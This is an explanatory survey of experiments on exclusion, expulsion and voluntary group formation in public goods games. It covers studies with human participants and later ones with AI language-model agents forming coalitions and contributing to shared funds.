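A group that readmits people gets their contributions back, but a shorter exclusion may be a weaker threat. Kittel and Neuhofer point out in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game* that, in theory, the length should make no difference when voting is costly, because selfish people would not vote for exclusion of either length. In their experiment, contributions were higher when exclusion was permanent than when it lasted one period, according to *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021).

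Baier and colleagues studied how people behave when they return from exclusion. In their experiment, teams of four played for 15 periods. Members divided 10 tokens between producing income and stealing it from one another, and two votes excluded someone for one period. People stole significantly less after they came back. But they also voted more often to exclude others, and they were more likely than other members to be excluded again, after controlling for several individual and team differences. Baier and colleagues interpret this as a stigma that makes it harder to rejoin the group fully.

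The team members also differed in productivity. A selfish member who was highly productive did best by putting 5 of the 10 tokens into stealing, while a less productive one did best by putting in 8. Less productive members had a stronger reason to steal, so the theory predicted that they would be the ones excluded. A group that expels people for their behaviour can therefore end up expelling those with the worst alternatives to misbehaving.

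A 2020 experiment by Solda and Villeval, which Baier and colleagues describe, compared exclusions of one and three periods. The longer exclusion increased cooperation more, but only when the experimenters set the length. When the group chose the length, letting people back sooner limited retaliation. Returning members may resent a long exclusion more if they know their own group chose it.

### Expelling the wrong people

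Members may expel someone by mistake or out of spite. About 18% of the votes in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment were against people who had contributed more than the average, but none of these people received enough votes to be expelled. In experiments where individuals could fine one another without a vote, they imposed between a fifth and a third of the fines on the highest contributors.

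Requiring several votes for expulsion also protects people from independent mistakes. Suppose each of the other 15 members has a 20% chance of wrongly voting against a good contributor. That person would have a 96% chance of being expelled if one vote were enough, as in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, but a 0.4% chance if expulsion took eight votes.

A majority vote protects members much less if all the voters rely on the same false information. Players in these experiments saw exactly what others had contributed, but members of real groups often cannot. A majority may also agree on a bad rule, like the harmful custom that members follow for fear of being shunned. Warnings and temporary exclusion limit the damage in both cases because they give an innocent person a chance to respond or return.

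Expulsion can also shrink a group until cooperation is no longer worthwhile. In Dannenberg and colleagues' game, two people who contribute everything get back only 80% of what they put in. In the game with 16 people, losing 4.5 members lowers a remaining member's maximum earnings from 32 units to 23. Expulsion does less harm when people believe the threat from the start, as students did in their second game with expulsion, and in large groups, where each member provides a smaller share of the benefit.

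### Threats that hide who would cooperate anyway

When everyone contributes to avoid expulsion, members cannot tell who would contribute without the threat. This matters if they later have to rely on each other when nobody can enforce the rules. For example, a union whose members pay dues only under pressure may not know how many would support a long strike.

Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014), in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, ran an experiment on exclusion with 150 people in Germany. In each repetition, three members of a group of five chose how much of 4 units to contribute to a small public good. The other two saw the contributions and voted on whether to exclude one of the three. Everyone then chose how much of 10 units to contribute to a larger public good, with no further threat of exclusion. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after each repetition.

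Some participants could see how much each person had contributed and could vote to exclude a particular person. Others saw only a list of amounts without names, so they could only vote to exclude one of the three at random. When participants could see who had contributed what, someone who gave nothing had a 72% chance of being excluded, compared with 5% for someone who gave all 4 units.

| | Visible contributions | Anonymous contributions |
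|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in the first stage, out of 4 | 2.42 | 2.14 |
| Average contribution in the second stage, out of 10 | 2.89 | 4.34 |
| Variation in second-stage contributions explained by first-stage contributions | 3% | 31% |

The threat of expulsion raised contributions slightly while it lasted but made them a poor guide to what people would do next. Participants realised this and relied less on first-stage contributions to predict others' behaviour when those contributions were visible. When contributions were anonymous, generosity in the first stage was better evidence of goodwill, and people who expected others to contribute more in the second stage also contributed more themselves.

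Average earnings were €4.58 with anonymous contributions and €3.35 with visible ones. But there were only five sessions, and when Hugh-Jones and Reinstein compared whole sessions, neither earnings nor second-stage contributions differed significantly at the 5% level. The result also depends on how much of a group's work takes place without enforcement. The second stage in this experiment had much higher stakes than the first. If expulsion had been possible throughout, knowing who would cooperate without it would have mattered less.

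Their theory also allows for groups that do better when members know less about one another. If members are already optimistic, learning that several of the others are selfish can reduce contributions by more than good news would raise them. Anonymity helps most when people are too pessimistic about the other members.

### When people who exclude others can survive

In the laboratory, expulsion worked because enough people were willing to pay for it. Over many generations, cooperators who leave expulsion to others might replace such people. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) presents a model in which people who punish others at a loss to themselves can still spread through a population that starts with none. This is one possible origin of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's "little morality".

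The cost that excluders can bear without dying out depends on who their neighbours are. Szolnoki and Chen (2017), in *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game*, simulated individuals on a grid who play public goods games with their four nearest neighbours and tend to copy those who do better. Cooperators contribute 1 unit and defectors contribute nothing. The game multiplies the total by 3.8 and shares it equally. Excluders contribute too, and prevent any defector in their group from sharing the benefit, at a cost that rises with the number of defectors.

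When the population consisted only of excluders and defectors, the excluders took over a large grid if this maximum cost was below about 6.7 units, more than twice the 2.8 units that an excluder earns from a game without defectors. Excluders can spread despite such a high maximum cost because only those at the edge of their territory meet defectors and bear any cost.

A small cluster of excluders has a more sharply curved edge than a large one and can bear less cost. On a 60 by 60 grid with a maximum cost of about 6.15, excluders and defectors were equally likely to win. With the same cost on a grid larger than 200 by 200, the excluders always won.

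In the simulations, ordinary cooperators helped the excluders rather than driving them out, even though they benefit from exclusion without bearing its cost. When ordinary cooperators were present, the population could eliminate defectors as long as the maximum cost of exclusion was no more than about 9.4. Above that, all three types coexisted, unless the cost was so high that excluders disappeared.

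These thresholds depend on individuals keeping the same few neighbours, which lets excluders form clusters, and on each excluder acting alone. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, expelling someone from a group of 16 took at least eight votes, so no one person had to bear the whole burden of enforcing the rules.

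## Finding out whether small cooperative groups grow

The groups in the expulsion experiments began at full size and could only shrink, but a snowplough club or a law office usually begins with a few people and may or may not attract more. Experimenters have let people form, leave, merge and rejoin groups while playing the public goods game to find out which rules help a small cooperative group grow.

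### When anyone may enter

Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, divided 90 students into ten populations of nine. Each population started as three groups of three and played 30 rounds. Before each round after the first, anyone could pay 5 units to join another group or start a new one, and no group could refuse. Players had 10 units each round. A contributed unit returned 0.6 units to each member of a group of three and 0.33 to each member of a group of nine, so its total value rose from 1.8 to 3 units. If everyone contributed everything, each member would get 18 units in a group of three and 30 in a group of nine.

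Players contributed 52% of their units on average, and there were about 41 moves between groups in each population. Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers, contributions in those groups then fell, and members left to start the cycle again elsewhere. People who contributed more over the whole game tended to move from larger groups to smaller ones. Ehrhart and Keser describe them as on the run from free riders, who kept following them.

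Players founded 32 new groups, and 21 of the founders contributed all 10 units while they were still alone. A unit contributed alone returned only 0.7, so this cost the founder 3 units on top of the 5 for moving, and nobody else benefited. It makes sense as a way to attract cooperative partners, but free riders could also see these contributions.

The payoffs explain why newcomers caused trouble. Suppose three people contribute everything and get 18 units each. A fourth who does the same raises this to 22, but one who contributes nothing lowers it to 16.5. The exclusion threshold, the contribution at which a newcomer leaves the others no worse off, is 2.7 units here. It is higher in larger groups, where one more member adds less value. From the sixth member on, the threshold for joining a group of full contributors was more than 5.5 units, but the average participant gave only 5.2. Members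 could not enforce any threshold.

*Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019) describes an experiment in which Robbett gave some people a higher return from the public good than others. Extra members lowered the return in one version but not in another. In both versions, people with high returns kept moving away from those with low returns, and crowding accounted for only about half of the movement. Many people apparently avoid free riders even when the free riders don't reduce their earnings, just as some people in the treaty experiments refused to join coalitions that would have been profitable for them.

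Under open entry, all nine players were in one group in about 7 of the 30 rounds, but these large groups did not stay cooperative.

### Sorting without growth

Free riders cannot follow cooperators into a group if the cooperators must also choose them. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005), in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, had players rank one another as partners. Sixteen people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Every three rounds, they saw each other's average contributions and could pay a small fee to rank the other players. A computer then grouped people who had ranked each other highly. Contributions averaged 70%, compared with 38% in groups whose membership never changed.

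The groups' average contributions followed exactly the order in which the computer formed the groups, with the most sought-after people contributing the most and those left over the least. Page and colleagues compared the middle of the game with the last round and concluded that most players were conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and that a minority cared only about money. Every group had four members throughout, so the experiment is evidence that mutual choice can produce a small cooperative core, but not that the core would grow.

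People can also sort themselves if membership requires a sacrifice. In a 2011 experiment by Brekke and colleagues, which Guido and colleagues describe, players chose between two kinds of three-person group. One kind paid each member a bonus, and the other gave the bonus to the Red Cross. People who had been generous in an earlier game tended to choose the charity groups, where contributions stayed high. When the second kind of group neither paid nor donated a bonus, few people chose it and cooperation broke down. The sacrifice therefore had to appeal to cooperators as well as deter free riders.

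Letting players choose their partners does not by itself produce this separation. Guido and colleagues compared experiments in which players formed the groups with experiments in which researchers formed them, and found no significant difference in contributions. Cooperators were no more likely to end up with other cooperators when players formed the groups.

### Voting on members and merging groups

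Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, gave groups a way to grow without letting everyone in. They also used populations of nine that started as three groups of three. Each player had 25 units per period. After every three periods, players could regroup in three steps:

- Anyone could leave their group and become a free agent.
- Those who stayed could expel a member by a vote of more than half.
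- Groups and free agents could merge if at least 60% of the members on each side agreed.

Players knew the average contribution of each person in their own group, but only the overall average of other groups. Leaving therefore also let a generous member of a stingy group show other groups their own record, rather than the group's average.

Each game lasted 15 periods with four rounds of regrouping, and all participants then played a second game under new identification numbers. In the main version, the total value of a contributed unit rose by about 10% with each extra member, from 1.46 in a group of three to 2.58 in a group of nine. In the capped version, it rose to 1.6 in a group of four and stayed there in larger groups. The marginal return fell with group size in both versions. The table's group sizes exclude the starting groups of three, and its contributions exclude unattached players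 and the last three periods of each game.

| | Value keeps rising | Value stops rising at four members |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 91% | 84% |
| Average size of the largest group | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Cases with a group of six or more | 46 of 56 | 7 of 48 |
| Groups of four or more that stayed intact at the next regrouping | 78% | 43% |
| Mergers between groups per game | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the main version, all nine players were together in 13 of the 56 cases (23%), the same share as in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment. But these groups of nine contributed over 99% of their units before the last three periods. Charness and Yang also ran fixed groups with the same payoffs, and those with nine players contributed 22%.

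Groups grew mostly by merging. Of the 23 mergers in the main version, 16 happened at the first opportunity, and 11 of those 16 were in the second game, when players had learned that merging early was beneficial. People were more likely to vote for a merger if the other group was larger or had contributed more. By the end of the first game, the groups were large enough to produce about 85% of the highest possible value per contributed unit. In the capped version, average earnings stayed at around 35 units a period, out of a possible 40.

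Cooperation again depended on the next vote. In the last period of the second game, in both the main and capped versions, 46% of players contributed nothing. Even so, groups in the main version had grown so large that players earned about 36 units each in the last three periods, as much as they would have earned in groups of three with almost full contributions.

### Why the capped groups stayed small

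The formula for the exclusion threshold also works with contributions in place of abilities. In the main version, a fourth member had to contribute 64% of what the others did to leave them no worse off, but a ninth only 18%, because the ninth member's arrival made eight people's contributions more valuable. In the capped version, anyone joining a group of four or more had to contribute as much as the average member.

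Larger groups therefore had little reason to keep a below-average contributor once the value stopped rising. Groups of four or more had 20 expulsions and 12 voluntary exits in the capped version, compared with 7 and 2 in the main version. No capped group with more than five members stayed intact through the next regrouping.

Growth also made expulsion a stronger threat. Charness and Yang considered a selfish player who faces the last vote and expects to be alone, or among free riders, if expelled. In a main-version group of nine, this player gains by contributing everything now and free riding after the vote if the others will still contribute at least 31% in the final three periods. That threshold rises to nearly 58% in a capped group of nine, and it is 50% in a group of four in both versions. A large group whose size is valuable can therefore discipline people who would free ride in a small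 one.

The cap affected group size much more than contributions. Players in the capped version still gave 84%, so being able to choose and reject partners can support high cooperation in small groups too. Economies of scale mattered mainly because they gave small groups a reason to combine.

### People who got a second chance

In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, expulsion was permanent, and most expelled players soon contributed nothing. In Charness and Yang's experiment, groups expelled only people who had contributed less than the group's average, and expelled players could join another group, or even rejoin the same one, if it would take them. The computer usually grouped players nobody wanted with each other. Two-person groups, many of which formed this way, still contributed 78% of their units. Even rejected players had a reason to contribute, because they needed a good record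 to get back into a larger group.

Charness and Yang count 39 of the 117 players, a third, as redeemed. These players contributed less than 60% at the start of the first game and at least 85% late in the second. The proportion was similar in the two versions.

This is good evidence that low contributors can change, but weaker evidence that readmission changed them. The definition does not require the person to have been expelled, and everyone began the second game with a clean record. Some of the 39 may simply have learned from the first game that large cooperative groups pay well. Permanent expulsion would probably have removed many of them before they learned this. But it might have frightened some of them into contributing from the start, and there was no version with permanent expulsion to compare.

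### Control over entry and over exit

Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, compared three rules for moving between groups: free movement, free exit with controlled entry, and free entry with controlled exit. According to Guido and colleagues, a controlled move needed approval from a majority of the group's members, who could see what the person had contributed in the last five periods. The game had 12 players and 20 periods, and extra members caused no crowding, so everyone could have done best in a single group.

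Controlled entry led to the highest contributions and the smallest groups. People whom a group had turned away contributed more until some group accepted them. But players earned less on average under controlled entry than under the other two rules, because small groups lacked the benefit of more contributors. Under controlled exit, generous people who could not leave groups with free riders retaliated by contributing less.

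The result changed when the same researchers introduced crowding in *Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009). Groups that controlled entry suffered less from crowding and came closer to the best size, and their members contributed more than members of equally large groups under the other rules. According to Guido and colleagues, total earnings rose and contributors no longer earned less than free riders. Members who control entry therefore tend to choose small groups whether or not large groups are crowded. As the theory of entry rules predicts, this helps when there is crowding and otherwise does harm.

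Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) use "entry" in a different sense in *Entry or Exit?*. They studied pairs of strangers who played a public goods game once, so their results concern motives rather than group size. Each player earned 60 points if neither contributed and 80 if both contributed everything. In the entry version, players first chose between playing and taking a guaranteed 61 points. In the exit version, they contributed first, saw what the other had done, and could then cancel the deal, which gave both players 61.

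Contributions averaged 22% when players could stay out, the same as when everyone had to play. Nosenzo and Tufano then raised the safe payment for staying out to 70 points. Half of the players took it, but the others still contributed only 22%. The people who volunteered to play were no more cooperative than the rest. A vote by members works differently, because members judge applicants on what they have done.

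The option to cancel raised contributions to 47%. If one player gave all 20 tokens and the other gave none, the contributor would get 40 points and the free rider 100. Cancelling raised the contributor's payoff to 61 and cut the free rider's by 39. People cancelled mainly to retaliate against free riders. The option also made contributing safer, which could have raised contributions even if nobody feared retaliation. Either way, the option's effect depends on the deal ending for both people. When someone leaves a larger group and the others carry on, as they did in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, the free riders who remain lose much less.

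### Groups that compete for members

People can also choose between groups with different rules. Guido and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players could move freely between a group whose members could fine or reward one another and one whose members could not. At first, only a third chose the group with fines. Free riders in the other group earned more, and some people joined them. Then contributions there collapsed, and people moved to the group with fines, where even former free riders began to contribute everything. After that, members used fines only occasionally.

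This is a clear case of a cooperative core that grew even though it could not refuse anyone. Free riders who followed the cooperators could expect to be fined for low contributions, so the core did not need to protect itself by moving away or voting on applicants.

Competition alone may help only groups that are already doing well. Ramalingam, Stoddard and Walker (2018), in *The Market for Talent*, studied pairs of groups with one member in common. The shared member divided a single endowment between the two groups, and the other members could attract more of it only by contributing more. The shared member favoured whichever group had started out more cooperative. That group kept its contributions up, while contributions in the other declined.

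The weaker group partly recovered when its members could see how much the shared member gave to its rival. When both groups could expel people by majority vote, neither group's contributions declined, and a poor start no longer determined how a group ended up. Ramalingam and colleagues also tried letting members leave, but almost nobody did.

### Comparing the designs

The table also includes Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, in which expulsion was permanent. The contribution figure for that experiment covers only players still in the original group.

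| Experiment | Who controls entry | Does size add value? | Can excluded people return? | Size reached | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrhart and Keser | Nobody | Yes | Nobody is excluded | Average of 4.6, out of 9 people | 52% |
| Page and colleagues | Players, by ranking one another | Size is fixed | Yes, every three rounds | 4, out of 16 | 70% |
| Ahn and colleagues, controlled entry without crowding | Majority of members | Yes | Yes, by applying again | Smaller than with free entry | Higher than with free entry |
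| Ahn and colleagues, controlled entry with crowding | Majority of members | Up to a point | Yes, by applying again | Nearer the best size than with free entry | Higher than with free entry, in groups of equal size |
| Charness and Yang, main version | 60% of both sides | Yes | Yes | Largest group averaged 7.1, out of 9 | 91% |
| Charness and Yang, capped version | 60% of both sides | Up to four members | Yes | Largest group averaged 4.5, out of 9 | 84% |
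| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | Nobody can enter, but half can expel | Yes | No | 11.5 to 14.8, out of 16 | 90% or more before the last vote |

Some of these differences have a clear cause. Charness and Yang used the same voting rules in both versions, so the value of size explains why groups grew in only one. Ahn and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and changed only who could block a move, so their results show the effect of the entry rule.

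The reason Charness and Yang's players contributed so much more than Ehrhart and Keser's is much less clear. Charness and Yang's players could expel people and merge whole groups, but they also moved for free, regrouped less often and knew what each member of their group had contributed. Charness and Yang's fixed comparison groups had no exits, expulsions, mergers or information about individual contributions. Any of these features, or several together, could have raised contributions. The table also can't be used to determine whether exclusion should be reversible, because the experiment with permanent expulsion started with everyone in one group and didn't allow anyone to be admitted.

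### Building a large group from a small one

*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) later dropped some of these features. It let people leave and merge groups in a weakest-link game, where a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Larger groups were again more productive. Large, efficient groups came to dominate most of the populations, and small seed groups seemed to set the standard early on. Leaving and merging can therefore be enough to produce large, efficient groups in a weakest-link game, but cooperation is easier there because someone who expects everyone else to work hard has no reason to slack. In a public goods game, individuals gain by free riding whatever the others do.

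The speed of growth may matter when size has no advantage of its own. In Weber's experiments on the same kind of weakest-link problem, managers who enlarged their groups slowly kept effort high, while those who enlarged them quickly mostly failed to. Fast growth worked in Charness and Yang's experiment, and they suspect this was because players had something to gain from growth.

A group that starts large may never agree on rules at all. In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied organisations that bind their members to contribute, which Kosfeld and colleagues had earlier studied in groups of four. Attempts to form one were about 45% more likely to fail in larger groups, although people's preferences were similar. They trace the failures partly to the voting rule and partly to people who had declined to take part and were less willing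 to change their minds when the group was large. A club that wants binding rules therefore has a reason to adopt them while it is small, because newcomers then only have to decide whether to accept rules that already work.

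## Forming groups of AI agents

Someone who assembles a team of AI agents has options that a law firm or a club lacks. They can give every candidate the same test as often as they like, so ability is easier to measure. They also decide how the agents communicate, which largely determines how much work coordination takes. Ten agents that all message one another need 45 channels, but they need only nine if nine of them report to the tenth. However, an agent may answer the same question differently at different times, which makes it hard to tell whether it would rather leave its group.

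### Groups that a designer chooses

An owner who controls all the agents can group them without needing their agreement, and can look for the partition with the highest total value. Computer scientists call this problem coalition structure generation. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which every possible coalition has a value, and a partition's value is the sum of its coalitions' values.

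The three least able people in the six-person example, with abilities of 4, 3 and 2, show how this differs from letting members choose. They produce 11.7 as a trio, but only 10.4 in total if the two more able people form a pair and the third works alone. A designer would therefore form the trio. Under equal sharing, however, the two more able people each get more as a pair, so they leave the third out.

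The standard exact method works upwards from the smallest coalitions. For each pair, it records whether the two agents are worth more together or apart. For each trio, it compares the trio's value with the value of the best way to split it in two, using the results for pairs. It continues like this up to the coalition of all agents. The work for *n* agents grows in proportion to 3^*n*, which is far less than checking every partition. With 22 agents, 3^22 is about 31 billion, while the number of partitions is about 4.5 quadrillion.

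Taguelmimt and colleagues sped this up by working out in advance which coalition sizes the search can skip. In the worst case, their program took 7.9 seconds to solve the problem for 22 agents, while an older method took 24.7 seconds. If the time tripled with each added agent, 30 agents would take about 14 hours and 40 agents nearly a century. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) therefore looks at methods that search a simplified version of the problem.

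The search also needs a value for every coalition, and 22 agents can form 4.2 million of them. Taguelmimt and colleagues generated random values, which is enough to test a program's speed. Measuring each value on real tasks, at one minute per coalition, would take eight years. In practice, a designer needs a formula that predicts a group's value from its members' abilities, and an inaccurate formula will produce bad groups even if the search works well.

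Stability matters again when the agents have different owners. One application that Taguelmimt and colleagues mention is delivery companies sharing trips. Each company can withdraw if it would do better alone.

### Asking agents which group they prefer

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied six agents that choose their own groups. The agents were large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Two were based on GPT-4, two on Claude-3 and two on Llama-3. These models date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

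Guo and colleagues first scored each agent from 0 to 1 on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. To value a group of *k* agents, they took the best score that any member had in each skill, averaged the three, and subtracted a coordination cost:

*v* = average of the best scores − 0.15 × *k*^1.3.

Members share this value equally. The cost grows faster than the group, so each member's share of the cost rises from 0.15 for a lone agent to 0.21 in a group of three.

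Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 episodes, each with one question for the agents to answer. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to stay in their group or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked every agent whether it would rather be in any other group or alone, and counted the partition as Nash-stable if none did.

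| How the agents decided | Partitions counted as stable | Same answer to an identical question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41.8% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 79% |
| Guo and colleagues' prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

Following the prompt, an agent considers the members' skills, how well these fit together, how well the group is likely to perform and the effort needed to coordinate it. The agent then states a preference based on its own expected share.

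### The value of acting alone

Guo and colleagues illustrate their formula with three agents whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). They compare a group of the first two agents with a group of all three, and point out that the trio has better skills but gives each member less. The first three rows of this table add what each agent would get alone, which they do not calculate.

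| Group | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Each agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Second agent alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third agent alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| First and second | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Every agent does about three times as well alone as in the pair, so no group should form.

Under this formula, the ablest member of any group gains by leaving, whatever the agents' scores. The average of a group's best scores cannot exceed the sum of its members' own averages, so an equal share of it cannot exceed the ablest member's own average. Each member's coordination cost is also higher in a group. A designer would not form groups either, because merging two groups always lowers the total value.

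The same problem affects the main experiment. By the formula, the six agents would each get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, no pair would give its members more than 0.19, and groups of four or more would have a negative value. Yet with Guo and colleagues' prompt, the agents ended up in 2.8 groups on average. An average that low means at most about 36% of episodes ended with everyone alone. At least about half of the partitions that Guo and colleagues counted as stable must therefore include an agent that would gain by leaving.

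This could happen because the stability check used the agents' answers rather than their payoffs. The prompt asked agents to judge coordination costs for themselves, and their estimates may have been much lower than the formula's values. The 73.2% is best read as how often six agents all said they were content.

The agents may have been right, because the formula does not suit the task. It credits six agents working separately with six answers, although they all answer the same question. When Guo and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers instead, groups formed from a mixture of models scored 81%, compared with 68–76% when all six agents used the same model. This suggests that combining different models helped.

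The result changes when no agent can do the task alone. Suppose the three agents in the example have the same abilities and costs as before, but earn 1 if their group scores at least 0.65 in every skill and nothing otherwise. Only the trio can do this. Each member gets about 0.12 after coordination costs and would get nothing by leaving, so the trio is stable. Whether a group forms depends on what its members could earn without it, so any prediction of group size has to start with those earnings.

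In an appendix, Guo and colleagues work through an example with two agents that have a single skill. One scores 1 and would get 0.85 alone, and the other scores 0.4 and would get 0.25 alone. As a pair, they would get 0.32 each. No partition is Nash-stable, because the weaker agent wants to join the stronger one, which then wants to leave. Guo and colleagues treat this as a special case that would not arise if the agents had several skills. Letting agents reject partners would also solve the problem, since the stronger agent would turn the weaker one away and both would stay alone.

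### When the answers vary

Inconsistent answers are a problem for any stability test that relies on asking agents questions. Checking six agents takes about 30 questions. If agents that should stay answered each question wrongly 2% of the time, a stable partition would fail the test 45% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers to each question, as Guo and colleagues did, would reduce this to 3 or 4% if the errors were independent.

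Across the prompting methods, more consistent agents produced more stable partitions. Consistency and stability also fell together when Guo and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random. At the highest temperature they tried, consistency had fallen from 86% to 51% and stability from 73% to 42%. They conclude that it matters more for agents to be predictable than to choose well.

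That conclusion comes partly from the test itself. An agent that always answered "stay" would be perfectly consistent, and six such agents would make any partition look stable. The prompts that made agents more consistent also brought their preferences closer to the formula, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Stability also fell as the number of agents grew, from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten. More agents means more questions, and so more chances that an agent will ask to move. The average group stayed at about two members. When Guo and colleagues doubled the cost factor from 0.10 to 0.20, the average size fell from 2.4 to 1.8. Theory also predicts a decrease, and the result suggests that a designer can influence group size through the cost of coordination. By the formula, though, the average should have been one in every case.

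### Language models in public goods games

In other experiments, agents decide how much to contribute to a group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with seven AI agents instead of people. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose between a group with sanctions (punishments and rewards) and one without, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members.

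Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed a quarter or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 94% | Over 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 72% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 69% | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 63% | 70% | 30% |
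| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 46% | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 27% | 28% | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that agents whose cooperation declined were more likely to cite game theory or their own payoff in their explanations, while the most cooperative agents more often cited the benefit to the group.

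The models also differ in how their developers trained them, so this result does not show that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributed more at higher levels, but the high-effort version had only one run, as did o1-preview. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike people in the original experiment, who punished more often.

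*ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a different ranking in a game where groups form only by mutual consent. Each agent lists the partners it wants, and agents that all list one another become a group. They then contribute to a public good worth 1.5 times their total contributions, which is shared equally. The reasoning model o3 achieved 88% of the highest possible total payoff, and GPT-4o achieved 45%. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models both achieved about 75%.

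High scores in this game are not evidence of cooperation, again because an agent can score as well alone. An agent with no partners that contributes 1 unit gets 1.5 back, the same as each member of a fully cooperative group of any size. Six agents that all refused one another and contributed everything would therefore score 100%. Group size makes no difference in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game either, since each full contributor gets 32 tokens back for 20 whether the group has one member or seven.

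### Managers and messages

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept groups at five agents and varied who was in charge. Each agent had 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, with a marginal return of 0.32. In some versions, a manager could see what each agent had contributed and take tokens from some agents or give them to others. The manager was permanent, changed every round, or faced an election every five rounds.

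When all five agents used the same model and had no manager, contributions varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed in every round and GPT-4o in almost every round, but both gave only about half their tokens. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases and Qwen Plus never did. In groups with a manager, Grok always contributed and Qwen did so in 56–76% of cases. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this increase to the manager's power to punish.

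Most of the apparent effect of managers could come from communication, because the agents with managers could send messages and those in the comparison groups could not. In a separate test without managers in the same paper, allowing messages raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to 62%.

The groups that mixed five different models are better evidence, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mixture that included Qwen, and hardly changed in the one that did not. In the mixtures that included both Qwen and Grok, the agents running those two models gradually reduced their contributions to close to nothing by the last round. A single Qwen agent grouped with four Claude agents kept contributing throughout.

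Such a group might have protected itself by expelling one of the two low contributors, but the game did not allow expulsion. It is also unclear whether the agents would have voted for it. Groups whose agents all used the same model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials of each version, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

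### Refusing and expelling partners

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let agents drop partners. Eight agents, built on small, freely available models, played 16 rounds. An agent that cooperated paid 5 cents for each of its partners, and each partner received 10 cents. Two cooperating partners therefore gained 5 cents each, while an agent that cooperated with a free rider lost 5 cents. After each round, agents decided whether to keep a randomly chosen partner or to add a new one.

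In one version with four different models, the average number of partners doubled from 2.5 to 5, out of a possible seven. When all eight agents used the same model, the more cooperative models gained partners and the less cooperative Gemma 3 lost them. This is the closest thing to a growing cooperative core among AI agents. However, each extra cooperative partner is always worth another 5 cents, so the best number is seven and only free riding would limit growth. Also, unlike members of a coalition, an agent's partners don't have to accept one another.

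Fardnia and colleagues found that agents' instructions had a large effect on cooperation. Agents with neutral instructions cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 93% for those told to maximise society's wealth and 89% for those told to maximise their own wealth.

Instructions also determined whether expulsion worked in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025). GPT-4o agents repeated a human experiment in which groups of four played a public goods game and changed partners every round. In one version, players could send notes about someone to that person's next partners. In another, they could also use the notes to vote someone out for a round, which took two votes.

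In the human experiment, contributions were highest when people could exclude others. The agents at first contributed about as much with notes alone as with exclusion. Exclusion raised their contributions further only after Cross and colleagues asked them, in an added prompt, what strategy would maximise their long-term earnings. When the agents were instead asked how they felt, they contributed less with exclusion than without it. Cross and colleagues were looking for prompts that would reproduce human behaviour, so the experiment shows that language models can respond to the threat of expulsion as people do, but not that they usually will.

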